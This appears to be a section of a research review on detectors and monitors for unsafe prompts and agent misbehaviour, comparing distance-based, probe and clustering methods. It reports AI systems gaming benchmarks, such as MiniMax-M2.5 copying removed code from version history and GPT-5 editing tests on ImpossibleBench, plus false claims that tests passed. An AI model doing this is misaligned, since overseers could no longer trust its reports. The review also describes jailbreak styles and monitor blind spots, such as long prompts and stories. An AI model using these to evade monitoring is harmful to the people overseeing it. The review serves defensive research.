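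The unfamiliar text may not account for the whole drop in AUROC. At the same threshold, the uncorrected detector caught 5% of the unsafe cases on Ministral in this experiment, compared with 68% in the main one. Harmless text can't affect that rate once the threshold is fixed. The main experiment gave the three unsafe categories equal weight, while this one pooled all the unsafe cases. If the detector missed most of the largest category, pooling would lower both its catch rate and its AUROC. The detector would then also have a serious weakness that the averages in the main table don't show.

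To correct the scores, Chen and colleagues labelled 1% of the unsafe cases (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. They then replaced the score s(x) with

g(x) = a_c × s(x) + b_c

where a_c and b_c are two numbers fitted separately for each cluster c. Clusters with few labelled cases stay close to values fitted on all the clusters together. Even with only about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC on the six models rose to between 0.730 and 0.892.

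The correction works because unsafe and unfamiliar harmless cases tend to fall into different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe cases, one to three contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones, and the two groups of clusters never overlapped. The correction can therefore raise the scores in one group and lower them in the other.

After this correction, FREQMASK-KM is no longer a one-class detector, because it has learned from labelled examples of both classes. If a_c is zero, every case in the cluster gets the same score. If a_c is negative, cases closer to the centre count as more suspicious. Chen and colleagues allow this because the unsafe cases are closer in some clusters. In the same comparison, the linear probe had AUROCs between 0.953 and 0.981, so FREQMASK-KM and the probe performed about equally well.

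The corrected detector also loses some of the generality that made a normal-only design attractive. Chen and colleagues took the labelled cases from the same collections as the test cases, so the results don't show how the detector would treat a third kind of unfamiliar text. A new attack disguised as a request for help might land in a cluster where the correction had lowered all the scores. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors without calibration or a similar safeguard, because an operator faced with many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more unsafe cases.

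Distance can also supplement a classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models (classifiers that label conversations as safe or unsafe) on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as an assistant claiming that a failed tool call had succeeded. They then combined a guard model with detectors of unfamiliar text, so that a conversation could be flagged for looking either unsafe or unfamiliar. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 39% to 45%. This was a bigger gain than they got from a guard model 20 times larger.

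Feng and colleagues set their thresholds on safe conversations like those in the training data, so the 45% doesn't account for false alarms on unfamiliar harmless ones. They built a test set for that problem from 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data as these turn up. This could work for a new language or a popular new use, but reviewers would still face a burst of false alarms each time, and someone would have to check that the new data were harmless.

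### Harm or dataset of origin?

High AUROCs in these tests may partly reflect differences between datasets. The safe and unsafe examples often come from different collections, with different topics, formatting and typical lengths. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this helps a classifier, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

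A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. A classifier identified the source dataset of 89% of prompts from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features.

These probes were trained on both classes, but a detector trained only on normal data should be at least as exposed to the problem. The same should be true of the conversation-stage signals that misled Kale and Vishwanath's probes. A probe can learn from its labels to ignore a difference between two datasets if each contains both safe and unsafe prompts, but a normal-only detector has no such labels to learn from.

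Including harmless text from the unsafe collections, as Chen and colleagues did, helps only partly. They compared each unsafe category with the whole safe test set, so a hateful sentence from ToxiGen was compared with maths solutions and Python code as well as harmless sentences from ToxiGen. The false alarms on HellaSwag and on requests for help show that the detector can react strongly to a new source. Unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text also formed separate clusters, which we would expect if the clusters partly depended on the collection a text came from.

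A cleaner test would leave one collection out of the reference set and compare only that collection's harmful and harmless examples. If both scored high, the detector would be reacting to the source. Three of Feng and colleagues' test sets partly control for source, because their prompts come from the same source as the training data and only the assistant's replies are unusual. In one, the replies flatter users and reinforce their beliefs instead of answering truthfully. Unfamiliar prompt wording can't explain a detection in these sets, but the replies could still differ from the training data in style.

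## Tests of detectors built from a few examples of the unwanted behaviour

The simplest behaviour-only detector flags a new case if the nearest stored bad case lies within a radius r. The distance can be Euclidean or cosine (one minus the cosine similarity). The builder has to choose only one number, r, but there may be no good value when few cases are stored.

### Tight and wide radii

Suppose a detector stores a single request, for a phishing email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords. Four new requests arrive, and the detector measures how far each one is from the stored request. The distances are invented for this example.

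| New request | Harmful? | Distance | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored request with two words changed | yes | 0.05 | flag | flag | flag |
| An email that teaches bank staff to spot phishing | no | 0.20 | pass | flag | flag |
| The phishing email again, disguised as a scene in a novel | yes | 0.35 | pass | pass | flag |
| A soup recipe | no | 0.80 | pass | pass | pass |

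The tightest radius catches only the near copy. The middle one adds a false alarm and still misses the disguised request. The widest catches both harmful requests but also flags the training email. No radius classifies all four correctly, because the training email is about the same subject as the stored request, while the disguised request is worded differently. A rule such as NN-PC, which sets the radius from the gaps between stored cases, can't set one from a single case. With five very different cases, it may set a radius that includes much of the ordinary traffic.

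The builder could store the disguised request too and keep the radius at 0.10, but every stored case adds a sphere that may contain ordinary requests. If each sphere holds 0.1% of them and the spheres overlap only by chance, a detector with 1,000 stored cases flags 63% of ordinary requests. The builder therefore has to shrink the radius as the collection grows, and the detector increasingly needs a stored near copy of each attack to catch it.

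The number of harmless prompts that a wide radius wrongly flags also depends on what people use the model for. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compares harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones, using trends in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) inside the model. Routine requests were easy to tell from harmful ones, but harmless prompts on sensitive subjects overlapped with them. The benchmark's harmless prompts on sensitive subjects include "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials," which a reviewer might well consider harmful.

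Ho tested how well stored answers predict new ones as the questions become less similar. Ho asked models whether they would make various statements, stored their yes-or-no answers, and predicted each answer from the answers to the most similar questions. When Ho excluded questions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the one being predicted, the correlation between predicted and actual answers fell by about 0.02 where it had been high and by about 0.10 where it had been below 0.7. Excluding questions with a similarity above 0.8 lowered the correlation by about 0.20.

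Ho also put the words "Hitler mode:" before each question, which changed many of the answers. The average similarity to the nearest ordinary question dropped from about 0.9 to 0.7, and predictions from ordinary questions became poor. They improved again when Ho stored activations from questions with the same prefix. Ho suggests that developers could store the activations of inputs that elicit harmful behaviour and use them to recognise it later. But every stored case had the prefix, so this experiment only shows that a detector can recognise an attack when it has stored examples of that attack.

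The radius a detector needs may also vary with the layer. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) examines jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. In a small test with 60 prompts of each kind, jailbreaks lay close to plain harmful requests at an early layer and moved towards harmless ones at deeper layers. A detector that stores a plain harmful request might therefore catch its disguised version with a smaller radius at an early layer than at a deeper one. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* that activations move progressively closer to high-risk regions while a model answers a jailbreak, so a detector could also catch the jailbreak during the reply.

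### Few tests use the unwanted class alone

Very few tests of detectors built only from examples of the unwanted behaviour have been published for language models. The clearest example is a company's test of its own product. Gilhuly and a co-author describe a guard from Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI applications. By default, the guard stores embeddings of ten jailbreaks from a public collection. It splits each new prompt into chunks and blocks the prompt if any chunk is within a cosine distance of 0.2 of a stored jailbreak.

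The guard blocked 86.43% of 656 jailbreaks, but also 13.95% of 2,000 ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the guard would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each true one. The high catch rate from only ten examples suggests that the test jailbreaks resembled the stored ones, which is plausible because public jailbreaks often reuse the same role-play templates. Gilhuly doesn't break the results down by type of attack, so the results don't show how the guard would handle an unfamiliar type.

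Splitting prompts into chunks helps find an attack inside a long text, but it also gives long harmless prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm, as scoring every token does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *HoloAegis*. Their detector uses the centres of clusters of safe and unsafe text. They compared it with a cosine-similarity threshold that uses only stored toxic prompts, and tested both on the same set of user prompts to a chatbot. They also reduced the share of toxic prompts in the training data to see how well each detector worked when such prompts were scarce.

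| Toxic share of training data | AUROC, both classes | AUROC, toxic only | False-positive rate when catching 90%, both classes | The same, toxic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.955 | 0.904 | 10.8% | 34.7% |
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.888 | 10.9% | 42.9% |
| 1% | 0.931 | 0.843 | 21.0% | 56.0% |

The toxic-only detector performed worse throughout, and its performance fell more as toxic examples became scarcer. With the fewest examples, it had to flag more than half of all harmless prompts to catch 90% of the toxic ones. The better detector differs in two ways, because it uses safe examples as well as toxic ones and replaces individual examples with cluster centres. Li, Liu and colleagues credit the centres, which smooth out the peculiarities of single examples. The safe examples could equally explain the gap, and separating the two explanations would require a test that changes one feature at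 a time.

### Stored attacks with a second check

Other systems store only attacks but don't use distance to make the final decision. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe the strategy behind each known jailbreak, such as giving the target model an amoral personality and telling it to ignore ethical rules, and then store embeddings of these descriptions. Their system, EDDF, describes and embeds each new prompt in the same way. If the cosine similarity to a stored description exceeds a threshold, EDDF retrieves the five closest attacks and gives them to a language model, which judges the new prompt. Otherwise, EDDF classifies the prompt directly. Xiang and colleagues add the judging step because a prompt can resemble known jailbreaks without being harmful.

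The tests of EDDF used known attacks and reworded versions produced with eight jailbreak methods. The harmless prompts were also difficult to classify because they included ordinary instructions disguised with jailbreak techniques. The table compares EDDF with two methods from *Rapid Response* (2024).

| Defence | Known attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
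|---|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Classifier on prompt embeddings | 36.4% | 44.7% | 12.3% |
| Guard model shown the closest attacks | 71.5% | 80.3% | 1.9% |

Rewording the attacks hurt both comparison methods but not EDDF. This suggests that describing the strategy brings differently worded attacks closer together, which a behaviour-only detector needs. But the guard model in the last row also received the five most similar attacks and did far worse than EDDF. The two systems use different judges and different ways of finding similar attacks, so the results don't show how much the descriptions contributed.

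The embedding classifier in *Rapid Response* is also not a behaviour-only detector, because it is a logistic regression trained on 6,000 harmless prompts and roughly as many attacks and synthetic variants. Databases of known jailbreaks often contain harmless prompts too. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) describes a detector that averages the labels of the nearest entries in such a database. Cosine similarity worked far better there than Euclidean distance. The embeddings presumably varied in length, since both measures pick the same neighbours when all vectors have length 1. *SALLIE* (2026) also searches for neighbours among both harmless and malicious prompts, but uses activations from the model's layers.

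The survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that is closer to the behaviour-only design. The method calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", and compares this gradient with the gradients for known unsafe prompts. The comparison uses only weights that Xie and colleagues selected beforehand as important for safety, so the method still needs a way to select them.

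In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested five lightweight defences, one of them based on vectors, on ten small open models. The defences made simple attacks less successful, but long prompts that hid the request in a story or a chain of reasoning consistently got past them. If a detector represents such a prompt by a single vector, the story may account for most of the distance it measures.

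### What ordinary examples add

In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how much ordinary data helps when unwanted examples are scarce. They trained linear probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten unwanted examples, probes trained with many ordinary examples did better on average than probes trained with equal numbers of both.

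The probe along the line between the two class means, from the theory section's Gaussian example, shows one reason. In each coordinate, random error in the difference between the means has a variance of

1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₊ is the number of unwanted examples and n₋ the number of ordinary ones. With five of each, the variance is 0.4. With five unwanted examples and thousands of ordinary ones, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. In 4,096 dimensions, the extra ordinary examples reduce the shift needed for one spread from 6.4 standard deviations to 5.4. The behaviour-only detector in that example needed 10.3.

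Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test a detector built without ordinary examples, so their result is only indirect evidence against the behaviour-only design. But if cutting the ordinary examples from many to a few makes a probe worse, discarding them all is unlikely to help. A detector needs ordinary examples to learn which differences are common among harmless cases, because five bad examples don't contain that information.

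Adding synthetic versions of the unwanted examples, written by a language model, also improved the probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding too many made the probes worse, possibly because the synthetic versions repeat accidental features of the originals, such as their topic or format, and so make these features look more important. In a behaviour-only detector, each synthetic version would also add a sphere, which would cover rewordings of the stored cases but not new kinds of misbehaviour.

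Larger models needed fewer examples of the unwanted behaviour to reach the same performance. This is encouraging for developers of advanced models, although spam and simple dishonesty may be easier to detect than a deliberate attempt to deceive. *testing few shot coup probes*, a post about detecting plans to escape or seize power, found that a few examples produced by the monitored model could improve a probe but might not be needed in some set-ups.

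### How kNNGuard works

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, present a nearest-neighbour detector that needs only 100 stored prompts and no training. It is a two-class classifier, because 50 of these prompts are safe and 50 are unsafe. Ronchetti took from it the rescaling and layer weights described earlier. The detector works as follows:

1. Place an instruction before each stored prompt that asks the model to classify it as allowed or not.
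2. Record the last token's activation at nine evenly spaced layers, then standardise it and scale it to length 1.
3. Do the same for the new prompt, and find the 13 stored prompts with the smallest cosine distance at each layer.
4. Let these neighbours vote, with closer ones counting more.
5. Average the votes over the layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes better.
6. Calculate a similar score from sentence embeddings, and combine the two.

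If d_i is the distance to neighbour i, and y_i is 1 for an unsafe neighbour and 0 for a safe one, the score at one layer is

s = Σ (y_i / d_i) / Σ (1 / d_i)

Suppose nine of the neighbours are unsafe and 0.5 away, and four are safe and 0.25 away. Each neighbour is weighted by the inverse of its distance, so the four safe neighbours have a total weight of 16, almost as much as the nine unsafe ones, which have 18. The score is 18/34, or 0.53.

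To combine the two scores, the detector measures how far each is from 0.5. If one is further away by more than 0.1, the detector uses that score alone. For example, given an activation score of 0.9 and an embedding score of 0.3, it uses the 0.9. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average. Scores of 0.7 and 0.25 average to 0.45 because their distances from 0.5 differ by only 0.05.

Unlike a radius-based detector, kNNGuard always finds 13 neighbours, however far away they are. If all 13 are equally distant, the distances cancel and the score is the share of them that are unsafe. The detector therefore can't flag a prompt just because it is unlike anything in the reference set, as a normal-only detector would. It also can't let a prompt pass just because no unsafe example is close, as a behaviour-only detector would.

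*kNNGuard* (2026), published by Mindgard, which developed the detector with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 score of 87.4% over six kinds of task. Three of the tasks mainly test topic, and the detector scored 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. If all six tasks count equally, its average on the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was only about 77%. The false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 26.3% on average. The F1 scores give little idea of how the detector would perform on rare behaviour, because they depend on how common unsafe prompts are in the test.

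The practical advantages are clearer. Building the reference set of 100 examples took 7.95 seconds, and checking a prompt took about 47 milliseconds, compared with 126 milliseconds for the best comparable guard model. A company could add a new attack to the reference set as soon as someone reported it.

### The audit on long prompts

Ronchetti tested whether kNNGuard still works when prompts are much longer than the stored examples. On harmful content, the score based on activations had an average AUROC of 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000. One likely cause is that activations drift as prompts get longer. Another is that a single vector has to represent the whole prompt, including any harmful passage in the middle.

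Ronchetti then tried several repairs, none of which required training. The table gives AUROCs for the long prompts, averaged over the two models.

| Set-up | Activations | Sentence embeddings | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate set of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate set, encoder for long texts | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
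| The same, reading the prompt in windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The repairs raised the activation score to 0.828, higher than on short prompts. But on long prompts, the combined score never beat the sentence embeddings alone. The best embedding result came from a small encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. Ronchetti found that the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts were about equally informative. The harmful subject evidently ran through the whole text, so a detector could do well on this test by recognising the topic.

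The results were very different when the task was to check whether a passage supported an answer. Sentence embeddings scored close to chance at every length, while activations reached 0.994 on short inputs. With short stored examples, the activation score fell to 0.556 on long inputs, and the best repair raised it only to 0.607. Two texts can cover the same subject in nearly the same words even if only one contains a false claim. Lies and false reports by an agent are probably more like this task than like hate speech, so good results on harmful content may be weak evidence that a detector would catch them.

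With so few stored examples, the choice of examples also affects the results. On the passage task, with inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, a mixture of short and long examples gave an AUROC of 0.853, while the separate long set gave 0.649. Ronchetti's explanation is that the long examples all had more than 512 tokens, so neither set covered 257 to 512 tokens.

### Distances to two class centres

A detector can also store one centre for each class instead of individual examples. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) calculate the mean activation of safe prompts and of harmful prompts at every layer. They compare the Mahalanobis distances from a new prompt to the two means, using the same covariance matrix for both classes. Finally, they learn a weight for each layer, setting many of the weights to zero.

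With a shared covariance matrix Σ, the difference between the squared distances simplifies to

D_safe(x)² − D_harm(x)² = 2(μ_harm − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

The terms quadratic in the activation x are the same in both distances, so they cancel. This leaves a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the boundary at each layer is flat, like that of a linear probe. A behaviour-only detector would use only the distance to the harmful mean, so it would keep the quadratic terms and, with them, the variation in thousands of irrelevant directions. Comparing the two distances can therefore work much better than using either alone.

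Using the activations of OLMo2-7B, the method averaged an F1 score of 90.2% over eight collections of prompts, against 88.9% for WildGuard, the best dedicated guard model in the comparison. On three other models, its average ranged from 86.0% to 88.3%. In tests on benign text, it flagged only about 1% of prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that 1,000 labelled examples are enough to match guard models. That is a small training set for a guard model, but far more than the handful of examples a developer might have of a rare behaviour.

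### Harm that looks alike

The HoloAegis detector stores up to 300 cluster centres for each class instead of one. It represents each prompt by a sentence embedding of 384 numbers, scaled to length 1. For a set of centres A, it calculates

U(x; A) = −τ log((1/k) Σ e^((x·a − 1)/τ))

where the sum runs over the k = 10 centres a that are nearest to x. U is low when x is close to some of the centres. With τ = 0.05, a centre whose cosine similarity to x is 0.1 higher counts about seven times as much, so the nearest centres dominate. The detector subtracts U for the safe centres from U for the unsafe ones, and a low result means that the prompt is probably unsafe.

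Li, Liu and colleagues report very different AUROCs for different kinds of content.

| Content | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.960 |
| Violence and harm | 0.895 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.885 |
| Illegal acts | 0.798 |
| Dangerous prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous (XSTest) | 0.625 |

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that a category is easier to separate when its members resemble one another. Sexual content has a distinctive vocabulary, while "illegal acts" combines five different kinds of wrongdoing. They call this a law, but a handful of categories can't establish one. Sexual content may instead stand out because its vocabulary is rare in safe text. The category results replace those in the paper's first version, which they withdrew for lack of traceable experimental records.

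The pattern is still plausible, and it would matter even more for a behaviour-only detector, because a tight radius can cover only a category whose examples lie close together. Examples of sabotage are unlikely to do so, since sabotage can take very different forms.

XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside dangerous ones. The AUROC of HoloAegis on XSTest fell from 0.731 with 30 centres per class to 0.625 with 300. Li, Liu and colleagues call this kind of distinction a hard limit of purely geometric methods. But the method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues also uses distances, and its F1 scores on XSTest were between 92% and 97%. The metrics differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the limit comes from the sentence embeddings or the stored examples.

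Li, Liu and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to WildGuard. On XSTest, this raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.94, but WildGuard had to check 96% of the prompts. On HarmBench, where HoloAegis was the better detector, the same rule lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.84. They therefore recommend choosing one of the two detectors for each kind of content, which requires labelled examples of each kind.

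## Evidence from model outputs, agent records and systems in use

HoloAegis and one branch of kNNGuard compare sentence embeddings, so those comparisons don't need a model's activations. The same approach works for anything a model writes and for written records of what it does.

Using outputs instead of activations lets outsiders monitor closed models, which they can use only through the developer's servers. It also lets a builder compare different models, because one encoder can embed all their replies, whereas activations from two models have no common coordinates. When a detector flags a reply, a reviewer can read the nearest stored texts and often see what they have in common with it. With activations, the reason two vectors are close may not appear in the text.

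If two agents both write "all tests pass" but only one ran the tests, their messages get identical embeddings. Records of the commands they ran would differ, so embedding agents' actions can be more useful than embedding their messages.

### Safe prompts as the reference set

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, build a detector using only safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. They embed each prompt with three encoders and draw a sphere around it that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the safe prompts. They then check whether a new prompt falls inside any sphere and count how many spheres contain it. Two further measurements use the prompt's neighbours among the other new prompts, so its score can depend on what else is in the batch. A Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM, fitted to safe prompts, combines these measurements into one score.

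The one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, and 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but only 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. The safe prompts in these tests came from the same collections as the reference set, so the detector could do well on OffensEval just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. Many of the dangerous prompts in XSTest are short, plain questions, which look much more like the reference prompts.

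Ganguly and colleagues used only English safe text and report AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in 14 languages. Their description of the data implies that the safe test prompts were also all in English. If so, a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also score well on Japanese. A fairer test would include harmless Japanese prompts.

### Comparing groups of agent runs

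Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use embeddings to help a person find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. Their tool compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on the same benchmark or by one model on different tasks. It works as follows:

1. Split each run into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as a command that searches a set of files.
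2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects.
3. Convert each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers.
4. Place the vectors on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
5. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and highlight the areas where one group is denser than the others.

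For group g at point p, the highlighting shows

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (mean of f(p) over the other groups)

where f is a group's estimated density. A reviewer clicks on points in the highlighted areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

The summaries are meant to keep topic and format from outweighing behaviour. Reading a few lines of code is the same kind of action in any project, but the raw commands contain different file names and return different text.

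Zhong and colleagues used the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks and found one new problem. In one of the benchmarks, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. For one model, MiniMax-M2.5, the map showed a distinctive cluster of commands that read a project's version history. That history still contained the original code, and the model had copied it.

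After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and it took almost four times as long to run. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks, and that MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer while the other four models each solved two fewer. The smaller losses could be partly chance.

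The tool also rediscovered two known problems. The coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 had used version history to find answers on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs. On ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass the tests, GPT-5 had edited the tests or written code to handle them as special cases.

### How much reading it saved

Zhong and colleagues also used the map to build a list of actions for a reviewer to read. At each step, they added the action with the highest product of a weight based on Δ and the distance to the nearest action already on the list. This favours distinctive areas but avoids showing the reviewer similar actions repeatedly. The table gives the average position on the list of the first confirmed misbehaviour.

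| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Worst fit to the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Spread over the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than reading at random. Preparing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost about $35, mostly for the summaries.

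These figures measure only the search within the group that misbehaved. The Commit0 data covered 15 models, and a reviewer who didn't know which one to examine would need a separate list for each. The first 20 entries also contained few confirmed cases, averaging 5.6 on Commit0 and just over one on each of the other benchmarks, which is enough to discover a problem but not to measure how often it occurs.

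The misbehaviour was also fairly common, at 17.3% of the group's actions on Commit0, 3.3% for iQuest and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench. A reviewer reading actions at random would need to read, on average, roughly one divided by that share to find a case, or about 10,000 actions if one in 10,000 were misbehaviour. Hodoscope might not reduce this number much, because misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

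### How this differs from a fixed radius

A detector that uses only normal examples and a fixed radius classifies each action separately, by its distance from those examples. Hodoscope needs a collection of runs and has no alarm threshold. It highlights actions that other groups rarely perform, even if those actions are close together.

The two methods can therefore miss different behaviours. MiniMax-M2.5 read version history so often that a normal-only detector built from its own runs would probably have treated this as normal. Hodoscope found the behaviour because it was more common in that model than in the others. If every model had done it equally often, there would have been no density difference to find. A single act of sabotage could be far enough from all stored actions to trigger a radius-based detector, yet be too small to notice on the map.

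The row for the worst fit to other groups' clusters is the closest comparison with a normal-only detector. Zhong and colleagues clustered the other models' actions with HDBSCAN and ranked the target model's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They even used known misbehaviour to choose the cluster size. They say the results were weaker because this method can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a concentrated pattern. However, they ran it on the flat map, so the comparison doesn't show how well kNN distance would work on the full embeddings.

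Comparing groups can also help when no single case is unusual. In a model extraction attack, someone tries to copy a model by sending it many plausible queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore compares a window of queries with benign traffic instead of judging each query separately.

Once a reviewer has found a pattern, a language model can look for more examples of it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of several language-model judges. This raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.619 to 0.684, but it lowered the true-positive rate of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-positive rate. The stronger judge may have focused too much on the examples.

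### One odd step in a long run

Splitting runs into actions also avoids representing a whole run by one vector. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tested the single-vector approach by embedding each step of an agent's plan, averaging the embeddings and applying standard unsupervised detectors to the averages.

He scored them by F1, which combines precision P with recall R (another name for the true-positive rate):

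F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. An isolation forest flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The test data contained 836 faulty plans and 1,000 valid ones. Flagging every plan would therefore give a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.63, and the one-class SVM and the isolation forest both did worse.

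Advani's explanation is that averaging hides a single odd step. Suppose a plan has n steps, which vary independently with standard deviation s, and one step is displaced by a distance D. The average moves by D/n, while its ordinary variation is s/√n, so the displacement measured in standard deviations is

D / (s√n)

If one step in a ten-step plan is 4 standard deviations from normal, it moves the plan's average by only 1.3 standard deviations of that average. In a 100-step plan, it moves the average by 0.4 standard deviations.

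Averaging may not be the only reason these detectors failed. Some of the faulty steps were reasonable in themselves but wrong for the task, such as searching for new apps while changing a phone contract. The averaged vector contains neither the task nor the order of the steps, so even scoring each step separately might not have caught these errors.

Trajectory Guard uses a recurrent network that reads the steps of a plan in order. Advani trained the network on 5,752 valid plans to match each plan to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. Training it to do both gave an F1 of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

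All the faulty plans used to compute the F1 scores were synthetic. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid plans, and he chose the alarm threshold using faulty plans made the same way. Inserting steps also makes a plan longer, so a detector could score better by responding to length rather than to the errors. The precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If one plan in 10,000 were faulty, that rate would produce more than 500 false alarms for each true alarm.

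Advani also tested the model on 3,802 attack records from a security benchmark and 184 failures of multi-agent systems, none of which he had synthesised. It caught 86% of the attacks and 92% of the failures. But these sets contained no valid runs, so he could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar format would have scored 100% on both.

Explicit rules are another way to use the order of steps. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal logs which tools an agent calls, in what order and under what conditions, and flags runs that break these patterns. In a test on a company's working system for finding software vulnerabilities, where testers had planted attacks, it caught 132 of 140 manipulated runs, including some where the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. Each step in such a run could look ordinary, so a detector that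 measured distances between individual steps might miss the problem.

### Monitors in production

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe classifiers that read the activations of Gemini, Google's main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They say their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

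These probes learn from labelled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts, so they are not one-class detectors. Security experts labelled many of the prompts, and the harmless ones include legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The selected probe scores short windows of tokens and takes the highest score. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompts itself.

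| Error | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

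The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long prompts, the same effect that Advani describes for plans. Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes some additional false alarms. One version that took the highest single-token scores missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues recommend combining the probe with a language model. When they sent the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. All these figures come from test sets rather than the running system, though some of the sets were built from real user traffic. The tests also cover only user requests, so they don't show whether a probe would detect misbehaviour by Gemini itself.

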